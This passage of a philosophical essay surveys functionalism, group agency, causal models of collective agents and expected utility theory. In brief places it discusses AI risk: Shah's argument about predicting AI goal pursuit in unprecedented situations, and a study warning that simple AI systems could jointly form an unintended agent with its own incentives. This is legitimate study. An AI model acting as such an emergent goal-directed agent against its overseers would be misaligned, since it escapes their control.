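Block answers several objections. An hour is long enough, because a system's organisation depends on what it would do given any input, not only on what it happens to do in that time. Slowness doesn't matter either, since we might meet intelligent beings whose conversations we could follow only on time-lapse film. Hilary Putnam had tried to exclude such cases by stipulating that nothing that feels pain can have parts that could feel pain by themselves. To test a more careful version of this rule, Block imagines travellers whose bodies gradually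 take in matter from another region of the universe, where the matter is made of tiny spaceships whose crews fly them to imitate our elementary particles. The travellers would surely still feel pain, although their bodies would then depend on what countless thinking crews do.

He concedes that a lump of grey tissue also seems unlikely to have feelings. But we know that brains have them, and we don't know that the nation does. The nation's screams aren't good evidence of pain either, because its designers built it to imitate us.

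Block's example is less damaging to a theory of agents than to a theory of the whole mind, because his doubts are strongest about feelings. During the hour that the system runs, the body would step around obstacles, look for an umbrella when clouds gathered, and stop looking when told that the forecast had changed. An observer could predict all this by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Philosophers who think that nothing can really believe or want without feeling won't be persuaded, but they are asking for more than laws of action.

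A much simpler machine of Block's raises a more serious problem, which is that almost any suitably wired device can satisfy a theory that contains only a few claims. Suppose one's whole theory of pain is that skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry wrinkles the brow. A device with artificial skin, a movable brow and a tape recorder could satisfy the Ramsey sentence of that theory and feel nothing. Similarly, the ball-fetching robot satisfies the three platitudes about the ball, and the fourth as well, with a few lines of code, but most people would hesitate to say that it believes anything.

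A richer theory can exclude the tape recorder. Some functionalists take the roles from scientific psychology instead of common sense, and include findings on how memories fade, for example. But such a theory also excludes an intelligent alien whose memories fade differently, which Block calls chauvinism. He thinks that every version of functionalism either includes too much or excludes too much. The choice of inputs raises the same difficulty. If the first platitude mentions signals in the optic nerve, the theory excludes the robot, but if it mentions only abstract patterns of input, the theory might include something like the economy of Bolivia. Common sense alone doesn't settle where the boundary lies, but a modeller can tolerate this more easily than a philosopher of mind, because the modeller can choose a boundary to suit a purpose and state where it is.

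### Is everyday understanding a theory?

Lewis's definitions assume that mental words get their meaning from something like a theory. Sellars told a story about ancestors who spoke only of outward things and behaviour until a genius invented beliefs and other inner states to explain what people did. Lewis agrees that this never happened, but hypothesises that our mental words mean what they would have meant if it had. He admits that he has not tested this hypothesis. His only evidence is that the platitudes seem to be true by definition and that many philosophers have found behaviourism plausible, both of which the hypothesis would explain.

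Alvin Goldman and other simulation theorists doubt that people rely on a theory to understand one another. To predict what a friend will do, you can imagine being in her situation, make the decision as if it were yours, and expect her to choose the same thing. This requires no general knowledge of how desires and beliefs combine, just as an engineer can test a model wing in a wind tunnel without solving equations for the airflow. Simulation is a kind of analogical modelling in which you use yourself as the familiar case.

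Heidi Maibom accepts that people reason about minds in general terms, but thinks that they use abstract models rather than near-universal laws qualified by "other things being equal". Godfrey-Smith describes a family of models that people adapt to the occasion. For example, we expect more of someone's beliefs when she is solving a puzzle than of a dog's belief that its owner is behind the door. He thinks that distinguishing several meanings of "belief" would not help, because there would be no end to them.

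If Goldman or Godfrey-Smith is right, Lewis is probably wrong about what gives mental words their meaning. The laws could still be true, just as Newton's laws describe a ball's motion even if the cricketer catching it doesn't use them. But the platitudes would lose the authority that comes from being part of a definition, and psychologists would have to test them like other hypotheses. Simulation also works best between similar creatures. You can put yourself in your sister's place more easily than in an octopus's or a robot's, so general laws would be most useful for the systems on which people have had the least chance to check them.

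### The cost of perfect logic

According to one of Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's platitudes, someone who believes that if p then q will typically come to believe q on learning p. If we drop "typically", treat every other valid inference the same way, and apply these rules as many times as possible, the agent's beliefs become logically closed, which means that it believes everything that follows from them. Theorists like this idealisation because they need to specify only the agent's initial beliefs and can ignore which conclusions it has drawn so far.

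A theory that assumes agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs cannot explain some ordinary behaviour. An agent that believes the axioms of arithmetic would already believe every theorem that follows from them, so it would have no reason to use a calculator or check a proof. Real people also hold contradictory beliefs without believing everything. In standard logic, however, every statement follows from a contradiction, so an agent with two contradictory beliefs would believe every statement, and a theorist could no longer predict what it would do.

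Merely keeping one's beliefs consistent can also take an unrealistic amount of work. Thirty yes-or-no questions have just over a billion (2³⁰) combinations of answers, and someone checking them one at a time for a combination that fits everything she believes might have to go through them all. Even a single step of inference isn't automatic. Gilbert Harman pointed out that a person who sees that her beliefs imply something incredible may give up one of them instead of accepting the conclusion.

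Some functionalists defend such assumptions by comparing them to Boyle's law, which describes gases under ideal conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the defence is that the laws of belief describe what normal people would do under ideal conditions. Davidson and others object that these laws are really norms for how people ought to reason. In their view, showing that someone's beliefs and actions at least roughly conform to these norms makes sense of what she does, which is a different task from finding its causes. Closure also compares poorly with Boyle's law, because physicists can calculate how far real gases depart from the law at high pressure, but nobody has a comparable formula for how many steps of logic a person will take. Brian Loar proposed a much weaker requirement, that people do not in general hold obviously contradictory beliefs. This fits both human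 beings and dogs better, but a theorist can derive less from it.

### The mechanist objection

Robert Cummins argued in 2000 that psychological laws do not explain behaviour, because the laws themselves need explaining. Psychologists usually call them effects. In the McGurk effect, for example, many people hear "da" when the sound "ba" is played while they watch a mouth form "ga". Experimenters can describe this pattern precisely, but telling a listener that he heard "da" because of the McGurk effect only tells him that other people hear it too. Similarly, "agents tend to do what they believe will get them what they want" may accurately summarise what agents do without explaining why they do it.

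The objection is especially awkward for anyone who defines beliefs by their effects. The doctor in Molière's play explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive power, meaning a power to put people to sleep. Saying that the dog went behind the sofa because it was in a state that sends dogs behind sofas seems little better. Cummins preferred to explain a capacity by breaking it down into simpler ones. For example, one might explain how a child multiplies large numbers by describing how she multiplies single digits, carries and adds. The dog's simpler capacities might include keeping track of hidden objects, choosing between goals and planning a route.

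In 2011, Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver went further, arguing that even an analysis of this kind is only a sketch of a mechanism, which becomes a full explanation once someone fills in the missing structural parts. They applied this to lists of subtasks, box-and-arrow diagrams, and explanations in terms of internal states. On their view, x, y and z in a Ramsey sentence stand for parts that a neuroscientist or an engineer has yet to identify.

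Facts about the parts can refute a functional analysis, so psychology is not independent of the study of the brain. Suppose that an animal's nervous system underwent no lasting change when the ball disappeared, and that the animal found the ball by smell. The analysis in terms of a belief formed by sight would then be wrong, even if the animal had gone behind the sofa every time. Lewis could accept much of this, since he expected physiologists to discover which states occupy the roles. The dispute is over whether the laws explain anything before that discovery.

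### Explaining by leaving things out

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice replied in 2014 that some explanations work because they omit the mechanism. When water, oil and air flow slowly through a pipe, they all move fastest in the middle, and their speeds fall towards the walls along the same curve. A computer model in which identical particles move on a hexagonal grid also produces that curve, although no real fluid resembles the model. A complete account of water molecules would not explain why oil behaves the same way. Batterman and Rice argue that we explain it by showing that the differences between the molecules do not affect the flow, as long as a few conditions hold, such as that particles conserve momentum when they collide.

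Their example from biology is Ronald Fisher's account of why so many species have about as many males as females. If males become scarce, a son will on average have more offspring than a daughter, so parents who tend to have sons leave more grandchildren, and the numbers even out. The argument works whatever genetic mechanism determines sex, provided that raising a son takes about as much of the parents' resources as raising a daughter.

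A demonstration of this kind would answer Kim's worry about jade, since it would explain why creatures with nothing in common internally obey the same laws. So far, we have only an outline of such a demonstration for beliefs and desires. An animal that is hungry, sees food behind a bush and walks the other way is likely to leave fewer descendants, and engineers scrap robots that do the equivalent. Selection and design could therefore push very different systems towards the same regularities. But this argument gives little reason to expect the regularities to hold outside the kinds of situation in which the systems were selected or tested.

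James Woodward's 2003 account of explanation offers a different defence of law-based models. He holds that explaining an outcome means saying how it would have been different if someone had intervened to change its causes. A generalisation can support such claims even if it has exceptions and nobody knows the mechanism behind it, as long as it still holds under some range of interventions.

The explanation of the dog's behaviour passes this test. If the dog watches someone carry the ball to the kitchen, it goes to the kitchen. If the ball stays behind the sofa but someone gives the dog a better toy, the dog stays where it is. The first change alters the dog's belief and the second alters its desire, and its behaviour changes accordingly. The doctor in Molière's play can offer nothing like this. Even the McGurk effect explains a little, because listeners who shut their eyes hear "ba" again.

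Woodward's approach also bears on another of Kim's arguments. Kim asked what the belief could contribute if a neural event is enough to cause the dog's movement. Several philosophers surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answer that a cause is something on which the effect depends in the right way, and that behaviour can depend in this way on beliefs as well as on neurons. Kim and others reply that dependence alone is not enough for causation.

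Cummins's objection therefore seems too strong. A law about beliefs and desires can explain why a dog went to the kitchen instead of behind the sofa, even if it doesn't explain how the dog's brain brought this about. Piccinini and Craver's version is harder to dismiss, because a law that holds under some interventions may fail under others, and predicting which ones usually requires some knowledge of the mechanism.

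### Prediction under new conditions

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has raised this problem for the intentional stance. Many arguments that AI systems could be dangerous depend on the claim that the systems will pursue goals in situations unlike any they have been in before. If calling a system an agent just means that the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour, one can ask why the stance is reliable. The evidence for its reliability comes from situations people have observed, none of which involved human extinction. Shah accepts the intentional stance as an account of the human concept of agency, but denies that it can support predictions about unprecedented cases. He thinks those predictions need another basis, such as details of how the system works, trends that can be extrapolated, or knowledge of what kinds of solution its training favours.

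One could reply by raising the standard and counting a system as an agent only if the intentional stance would also predict its behaviour correctly in new conditions. But we would then need evidence that the system meets this higher standard, and that evidence has to come from assumptions about its internal design or how it learned, much as Shah says.

The dog and the robot have both satisfied the platitudes about the ball on every trial. Now somebody drags the sofa across the room while both watch, with the ball still trapped behind it. The dog may well follow the sofa, but the robot drives to the old spot because it has stored the ball's position as coordinates. A theorist could not have predicted this failure from the Ramsey sentence, but an engineer who knew how the robot stored positions could have. Finding out how a neural network stores information is much harder, because nobody designed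 its internal states one by one.

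## Group agents, where the three strategies disagree

A company's parts are easier to examine than a neural network's because they are people, who can say what they believe and want. Suppose three partners own a removals firm. Customers may say that the firm wants to expand, or that it thinks a rival charges too little. Reductionists about group agents hold that such statements are shorthand for facts about the partners and how they deal with one another. Anti-reductionists hold that the firm is an agent over and above its members. The answer affects how we should explain what companies, churches and states do, and whether we should hold them responsible for it.

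### Building a group from individual plans

Bratman uses creature construction, Grice's method of adding capacities one at a time. In outline, he starts with a creature that acts on whichever desire is strongest at the moment. It would abandon most long tasks halfway, so he gives it plans, which settle in advance what it will do. Two planners who want to carry a piano downstairs must also fit their plans together, so he gives each of them a plan about both of them. Each intends that they carry the piano together and that they do so in a way that fits the other's plans, and both know this about each other. If one is heading for the front door and the other wants to lower the piano from a window, these intentions give them a reason to agree on a route.

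In Bratman's construction, the pair has no mind of its own, and the partners need no special "we-intention" or joint commitment beyond their ordinary intentions.

His account is limited to what he calls modest sociality, meaning small groups where nobody has authority over anyone else. It covers three equal partners but not a company with a chief executive and four thousand employees. A reductionist who wants to extend it to the company has to add steps for orders, written rules, and colleagues who have never met.

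### Arguing from a person to a group

The philosopher Raimo Tuomela bases his idea of a group agent on an analogy with a person. Like a person, a group acts for reasons. Its members coordinate their actions much as a person coordinates the movements of her limbs. They are committed, as a group, to what the group does, as a person is committed to what she intends to do.

A group can act only through its members, so Tuomela infers that its members must largely think in what he calls the we-mode when it acts as a group. A partner in a firm who thinks in the we-mode sets aside his private reasons when he acts for the firm. He turns down a job near his home if one across town is better for business, and he answers to the other partners for doing his share. The partners also succeed or fail together. If the firm pays off its van, that goal is met for all of them.

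Tuomela uses the analogy to argue that such groups can act autonomously and bear moral responsibility. But in his view, a person's mental states are about things because of her biological nature, while a group's are about things only because its members treat the group as having them. A firm has no body or sensations and cannot blush, even if its partners feel ashamed together. He concludes that groups share some functional features with human agents but are never full agents in the flesh-and-blood sense.

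How much these differences matter depends on what we want to infer, so we can't tell from the analogy alone which inferences are safe. For example, a firm's lack of sensations probably doesn't affect whether it can keep a contract, but it may affect whether there is any point in punishing it.

### Conditions for any agent

List and Pettit start from the three features they expect of any agent: representational states, motivational states, and the capacity to process both and act on them. The removals firm's accounts and booking calendar represent its situation, and its targets specify what it is trying to achieve. When a van breaks down on the morning of a job, the firm hires another. The conditions don't require nerve cells or meshing plans, and the partners need not share beliefs or desires.

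List and Pettit add a requirement of rationality to derive more than these features allow. A firm that judged both that it could and that it could not afford a second van would have no basis for deciding whether to buy one, so its judgements should at least be consistent. A firm has no senses of its own, so it has to form its judgements from those of its members, and there are mathematical limits on how it can do so.

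### Three judges and a contract

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, illustrate the difficulty with a case from legal scholarship. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant's behaviour breached it (q). The judges' opinions are as follows:

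| | p: valid contract | q: breach | p and q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but majorities accept p, accept q and reject "p and q". The court therefore finds the defendant not liable if it votes on liability directly, but liable if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from the results. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, because it can arise whenever a group reasons together about connected questions.

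In another of their examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will vote for the sacrifice only if they believe that the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different point, so two of the three accept each point, but all three vote against the sacrifice.

The questions can also come up months apart. A political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September, it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Unless it is willing to borrow, its earlier votes may have committed it to cuts that most of its members oppose.

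### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting is only one possible rule, and a cleverer one might seem to avoid the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule can do so while meeting three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts any combination of judgements that the members might hold, provided that each member's own judgements are rational.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members swap their sets of judgements with one another.
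- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

A set of judgements counts as rational if it is complete (it contains each proposition under consideration or its negation), consistent (it never contains both) and deductively closed (it contains every proposition under consideration that follows from the others in it). The theorem is that no rule meeting the three conditions always gives the group a rational set. It applies to any group of two or more that considers p, q, "p and q" and the negation of "p and q".

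The table above is enough to prove the theorem for three people. Two judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both p and q". By anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the court has to accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it accepts p and q while denying that both are true. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", because it has rejected "not both p and q". But "p and q" entails p, which the court has also rejected. The argument doesn't assume majority rule, so requiring two thirds or unanimity would not help.

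Larger groups can split in a similar way. Suppose that in a group of five, two members accept both p and q, one accepts only p, one accepts only q, and one accepts neither. Each of the three propositions then has three supporters, and the same contradiction follows.

A group can escape by giving up one of the requirements. If its members are sufficiently alike, it does not need a rule that handles every combination of views. List showed that majority voting works for an odd number of members if they can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The group's judgements are then those of the person in the middle. The three judges cannot form such a line, because each of them disagrees with both of the others on one question (Judge 3 on liability, Judges 1 and 2 on p and q), so all three would have to stand at an end.

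If a group gives up anonymity, one person can decide for everyone, or step in when the votes conflict. List and Pettit think company directors often have this authority implicitly. If the court gives up systematicity, it can vote on the premises alone. A group can also leave some questions undecided, although a court that acted only on unanimous judgements would decide nothing in this case.

List and Pettit admit that systematicity is a demanding condition. Much later work has studied weaker conditions and the agenda, the set of propositions a group considers. In *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2009) determined which agendas allow a group to judge one proposition at a time while, for example, treating its members alike or giving none of them a veto. Problems arise from logical connections between the propositions. A committee can safely use majority voting to choose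 both the colour of its new office and the date of its next party, because the two questions are logically independent.

### Are groups agents over and above their members?

In *Group Agency and Supervenience*, List and Pettit conclude that a rational group's judgements depend on its members' judgements set by set, not proposition by proposition. Suppose the court always votes on the premises. In the case above, the judges' own views on liability are no, no and yes, and the court finds the defendant liable. Now suppose Judges 1 and 2 both think there was neither a contract nor a breach, while Judge 3 still accepts both. The judges' views on liability are the same as before, but the court now rejects both premises and finds the defendant not liable. Someone who knew only each judge's view on liability could not tell what the court had decided.

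The voting procedure also affects the verdict. Given the opinions in the table, two courts with identical judges would reach opposite verdicts if one voted on the premises and the other on the conclusion.

In *Group agency* (2011), List and Pettit argued on grounds like these that some groups really are agents over and above the individuals who compose them. List nevertheless describes the foundations of group agency as "individualistic", since the members' judgements and the procedure together determine what the group judges. The theorem therefore refutes a simple kind of reduction, in which the group believes something just when enough of its members do, but not Bratman's kind. He could say that the judges plan to follow a certain procedure, that these plans mesh, and that the verdict follows from the plans together with the judges' opinions.

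Flanagan (2017) accepts the results about aggregation but rejects the anti-reductionist conclusion. He reads List and Pettit as tacitly assuming that a group's intention need not follow from its members' attitudes according to a rule such as majority. He thinks this assumption is false and that the results instead show that group agency, unlike individual agency, is non-rational. If he is right, laws that assume rationality do not cover groups. The dispute is partly about how groups actually decide. A company whose directors overrule any vote that would commit it to a contradiction seems to be at least as consistent as most people.

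Another difficulty is how a group agent begins. Pettit holds that one comes into existence when a set of individuals undertakes to reason collectively. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds this puzzling because the collective seems to need to be an agent already to do so. Bratman's construction suggests an answer, which the general conditions leave out. Three people with meshing plans can sign a partnership agreement together without yet being a single agent, and the agreement can then set up the procedure that makes them one.

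Pettit (2023) has since distinguished five elements of group agency: purposive flexibility, individual acquiescence, authorising a voice, constructing a voice, and a capacity for commitment. At least one of these, the acquiescence of individual members, cannot be a condition for agency in general, since a dog has no members to acquiesce. Pettit's later account describes groups in more detail than the original three features did, but it no longer applies to every agent.

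Sarkia noticed that most philosophers who build agents up from simple parts have favoured reducing group agents to individuals, while those who reason by analogy or from general laws have often treated groups as irreducible in at least some respects. He warns against reading much into this pattern, because Bratman has used creature construction both for and against reduction. Theoretical modelling also seems to be compatible with either view, since Flanagan draws a reductionist conclusion from the results that List and Pettit use against reduction. Philosophers who already expect a reduction to succeed may also be more likely to choose a method that starts with parts.

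### Agents in a causal model

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a precise test for whether a particular group is an agent, something neither side in this debate offers. They ascribe agency to a group when its behaviour can be predicted by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. This is close to applying Dennett's intentional stance to the whole group. Their main concern is that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form an agent with abilities and goals that none of them has individually.

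Their models have two layers. One contains ordinary variables, such as the cost of fuel, the price the removals firm charges and its profit, with arrows from causes to effects. The other contains a mechanism for each variable, which determines how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the price is the firm's pricing policy. Mechanisms can respond to one another, so if customers become more sensitive to price, the firm may adopt a new policy.

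A mechanism is an agent, relative to a utility function U, if it responds rationally to every context, where a context is a setting of all the other mechanisms. Jørgensen and colleagues mainly use a standard called best response. The policy s that the mechanism adopts in context c has to satisfy

s ∈ arg max E[U | s, c],

which means that no other policy would give a higher expected utility in that context.

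This definition is too broad on its own. If U is constant, every policy maximises it, so anything counts as an agent, including Dennett's lectern. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two contexts. A simple thermostat fails this test. If somebody rewires the radiator so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold, whereas a tenant would soon change her policy.

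### When one model abstracts another

To ask whether the three partners form one agent, a modeller needs a low-level model of the partners and a high-level model of the firm. The modeller matches each high-level variable with one or more low-level variables, then writes two translations. One converts values, such as three votes into one decision. The other converts interventions, such as a change in the partners' preferences into a change in the firm's utility function.

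The modeller can predict the effect of an intervention on the partners by working it out in the low-level model and translating the result, or by translating the intervention first and working out its effect in the high-level model. The high-level model is an abstraction of the low-level one if both methods give the same probabilities for every intervention that has a translation, and also when nobody intervenes. It is a strong abstraction if, in addition, every setting of a high-level mechanism corresponds to some low-level intervention.

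Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to a type of learning program called an actor-critic system. The critic aims to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. The system as a whole seems to aim at the reward itself, although neither part does.

Suppose that action 0 leads to a good state with probability 0.3 and action 1 does so with probability 0.8. The system receives a reward with probability 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 otherwise. An accurate critic predicts 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 for action 0 and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for action 1, so the actor chooses action 1. A single agent that aimed at the reward would make the same choice. If somebody swaps the two reward probabilities, the predictions become 0.66 and 0.26, and both the actor and the single agent switch to action 0. The two models agree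 for all values of the probabilities, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the single-agent model is a strong abstraction of the original.

The high-level model also explains why the system behaves as if it had an incentive to influence the state. A standard test for single-agent diagrams suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has this incentive, but the combined agent in the high-level model does.

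### What Proposition 16 rules out

A high-level variable cannot be a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold (Proposition 16). First, the high-level model is a strong abstraction. Second, the translation keeps all the information on which the variable's behaviour depends, so that different low-level inputs remain different. Third, the mechanisms of the parts that make up the variable are independent, meaning they stay the same whatever the other mechanisms do.

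Suppose each clerk in an office follows a fixed rulebook. Showing that the office is a non-trivial agent would require finding two contexts in which its policy differs. Because the abstraction is strong, changes to the low-level mechanisms outside the office can produce both contexts. But the clerks follow the same rules in both, so they, and therefore the office, respond to the same inputs in the same way.

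The condition about information matters because a coarse description can make fixed rules look flexible. Suppose the clerks replace a van after a theft and retrain the driver after a crash, but the high-level model records both events as "a loss". If thefts become more common, the office will seem to have switched from retraining drivers to replacing vans, even though the clerks are still following the same rules.

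The proposition gives only a negative test. If an office is a non-trivial agent and the other conditions hold, at least one clerk must adjust to circumstances. That clerk need not be an agent, since the clerk may not adjust rationally. A group of flexible members need not be an agent either.

Jørgensen and colleagues show that even members with exactly the same goal may not form a group agent. Suppose two partners choose separately between a northern and a southern depot. Each gains 1 if both choose north, 2 if both choose south, and nothing if they choose differently. If both have chosen north, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent with the same utility would always choose south, so the high-level model does not match the partners' behaviour. If each partner instead assumes that the other will adapt to their choice, both choose south and the model matches.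 In both cases, one partner's goal is satisfied exactly when the other's is, as Tuomela requires, but whether they act as one agent depends on how they reason.

### Countries as agents

Few real groups will match a high-level model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how close a group comes. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country should pollute. A citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is their country's pollution, Q is the total across all countries, and a, b and d vary from person to person. The high-level model treats each country as an agent with a utility function of the same form. The researchers then change the citizens' preferences and check how well this model predicts the resulting pollution, compared with a baseline that always predicts the original level.

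The model's error is 95 per cent lower than the baseline's under a scheme that uses payments to make honest voting worthwhile and then maximises the citizens' total utility. This is expected because the sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as the country's utility, so the abstraction is exact and the remaining error comes from estimation. The error is still 89 per cent lower when each country adopts the median vote, but it is 9 per cent higher when a randomly chosen citizen decides for each country.

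The last result adds to List and Pettit's theory by showing that consistency at one time is not enough to make a group a useful object of prediction. A country's judgements under a dictator are always consistent, since they are those of one consistent person. But if the dictator changes at random, so do the country's aims, and an observer can't predict much by asking what the country wants.

This work connects a law-based account to facts about the parts, but incompletely. Its definition of an agent is as general as List and Pettit's, and applies equally to a partner, a firm and an actor-critic system. The conditions for abstraction specify how the members must behave for that definition to apply to the group, and Proposition 16 derives a conclusion about the group from a fact about its members. The conditions for abstraction cover interventions as well as past behaviour, so a good record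 of prediction is not enough to meet them.

However, these models represent the parts only as policies that respond or fail to respond. A modeller has to find out by other means whether a real clerk or program adjusts its behaviour, and that may require looking inside it. The models also describe policies already in equilibrium, so they don't show how partners learn to work together or how long it takes. According to Jørgensen and colleagues, a theory that predicts when collective agents will emerge still needs to be developed.

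## Expected utility theory as a set of laws for choice

Jørgensen and colleagues assume that an agent has a utility function and picks the policy with the highest expected utility. Expected utility theory states the conditions an agent's choices must meet for this assumption to hold. Economists apply the theory to people, households and firms, and some treat one person at different times as several agents. Unlike the platitudes about beer and rain, the theory gives numerical predictions. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved its central theorem in 1947.

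### Four axioms and a theorem

The theory concerns choices between lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to 1. A firm that bids for a contract faces a lottery between winning and losing it, and a certain outcome is a lottery with probability 1. L ≽ M means that the agent likes L at least as much as M, L ≻ M that it strictly prefers L, and L ~ M that it is indifferent. The mixture pL + (1 − p)M leads to L with probability p and otherwise to M. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists the four axioms in order to test language models against them. For any lotteries L, M and N:

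- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, so L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M, so M ~ pL + (1 − p)N for some p from 0 to 1.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not change which is better, so L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for any p above 0.

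The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢu(xᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that L and M give to the outcome xᵢ. Each sum is an expected utility.

The proof shows how to find u. Let A be the best outcome and C the worst, with u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Continuity implies that every other outcome is exactly as good as some lottery between A and C, and the outcome's utility is the chance of A in that lottery. Independence lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its matching lottery between A and C. Every lottery then reduces to one overall chance of A, which equals its expected utility. Independence also implies that the agent prefers a higher chance of A to a lower one.

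The numbers 1 and 0 are arbitrary. If the expected values of u represent an agent's preferences, so do those of αu + β for any positive α and any β, but those of no other function. Utility is like temperature in that only ratios of differences are meaningful. It would be wrong to call 20 °C twice as hot as 10 °C, but the step from 10 °C to 30 °C is twice the step from 30 °C to 40 °C in Fahrenheit too. Choices between outcomes that are sure to happen reveal only the order of the outcomes, so any numbers in that order represent them. Since each agent's scale has its own zero and unit, the theorem gives no way to compare one agent's utility with another's.

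### What one indifference implies

Suppose that the removals firm would most like a large new contract (A), would next like to keep its present one (B), and would least like to have no work (C). It is indifferent between keeping B for certain and a 70 per cent chance of A, otherwise C. Then

u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

A 60 per cent chance of A has an expected utility of only 0.6, so the firm must prefer to keep B. If we instead set u(A) = 100 and u(C) = 20, B has a utility of 76 and the gamble has an expected utility of 68, so the prediction is the same.

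The theory also makes predictions that are harder to guess. Suppose the firm's present client may go bankrupt, so that staying gives a 50 per cent chance of B and otherwise C. Staying is then worth 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The firm must now prefer even a 40 per cent chance of A, although it turned down a 60 per cent chance when its present contract was safe.

The derivation didn't depend on how the firm decides, whether by voting, consulting a spreadsheet or leaving everything to the eldest partner. The same reasoning would apply to a woman choosing between jobs or a family deciding whether to move. But how a firm decides can affect whether it satisfies the axioms. Suppose one partner ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. By two votes to one, they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the firm's preferences are not transitive even though each partner's are.

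### Description, norm and summary

Because the theorem is mathematical, an experiment can refute only the descriptive claim that a particular agent satisfies the axioms. Many theorists instead read the axioms as norms for how an agent ought to choose. A woman who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A should be willing to pay a penny each time she swaps one option for another she prefers. After three swaps she has her original option back and is three pence poorer. This gives her a reason to change her preferences, but it is not evidence that nobody has such preferences.

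On a more modest reading, the agent chooses as if it were maximising utility. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage gave the example of an expert billiards player, who makes his shots as if he could solve the equations of motion. Read this way, the theory still predicts choices nobody has yet observed, so it can be wrong. However, a utility function inferred from an agent's choices only summarises them, so citing it explains little about any single choice.

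The axioms of expected utility theory can be read as a definition of rationality or as predictions about how people choose, and the two readings are easy to confuse. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), decision theorists arrived at the axioms by asking how to define rationality. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky then tested the axioms as predictions and found that people systematically violate them.

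### The Allais pattern

The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known violation in 1953. In a common version, somebody draws one of 100 tickets, and you choose in advance how the tickets pay:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Risky 1 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Safe 2 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
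| Risky 2 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer Safe 1 to Risky 1, but Risky 2 to Safe 2. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0. Preferring Safe 1 means that

u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.89u(1m), so 0.11u(1m) > 0.10u(5m).

Preferring Risky 2 means 0.10u(5m) > 0.11u(1m). No utility function can satisfy both this inequality and the one from the first choice. Caution about large gambles doesn't explain the pattern, because a cautious agent would just have a lower u(5m), which must still be the same in both choices.

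In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option you take, so by independence they should not affect your preference. Without that column, the two choices are identical.

Even so, an axiom other than independence may be at fault. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) cites the philosopher Isaac Levi, who in 1986 explained the same choices by keeping independence and dropping the assumption that people can compare any two options. A failed test of Newton's laws similarly leaves open which assumption to reject.

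The pattern refutes the theory as a general description of how people choose, but it is less clear whether it also refutes the theory as a standard of rational choice. Savage admitted that his own choices had followed the pattern. When he rearranged the options by ticket, he decided that he had made a mistake and changed his second choice to the safer option. Allais thought that the choices were reasonable and that the theory was wrong about what rationality requires.

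### Does everything maximise something?

Critics have also made the opposite complaint, that no behaviour could refute the theory. The woman who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A no longer has circular preferences if we count "A when B was the alternative" and "A when C was the alternative" as different outcomes, and do the same for B and C. There are then six outcomes, and each occurs in only one choice. More crudely, we could assign utility 1 to whatever an agent does and 0 to everything else, in which case even Dennett's lectern would maximise utility.

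The philosopher John Broome replied in the early 1990s that theorists may redescribe outcomes only within limits. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps, staying at home to visiting Rome, and climbing to staying at home. Maurice explains that climbing frightens him and sightseeing bores him, but that it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone climbing. For him, staying at home after refusing a climb is therefore a different outcome from staying at home after refusing Rome. On Broome's principle, outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Avoiding cowardice is arguably such a difference. If Maurice could say only that he had turned down different alternatives, his preferences would still be intransitive.

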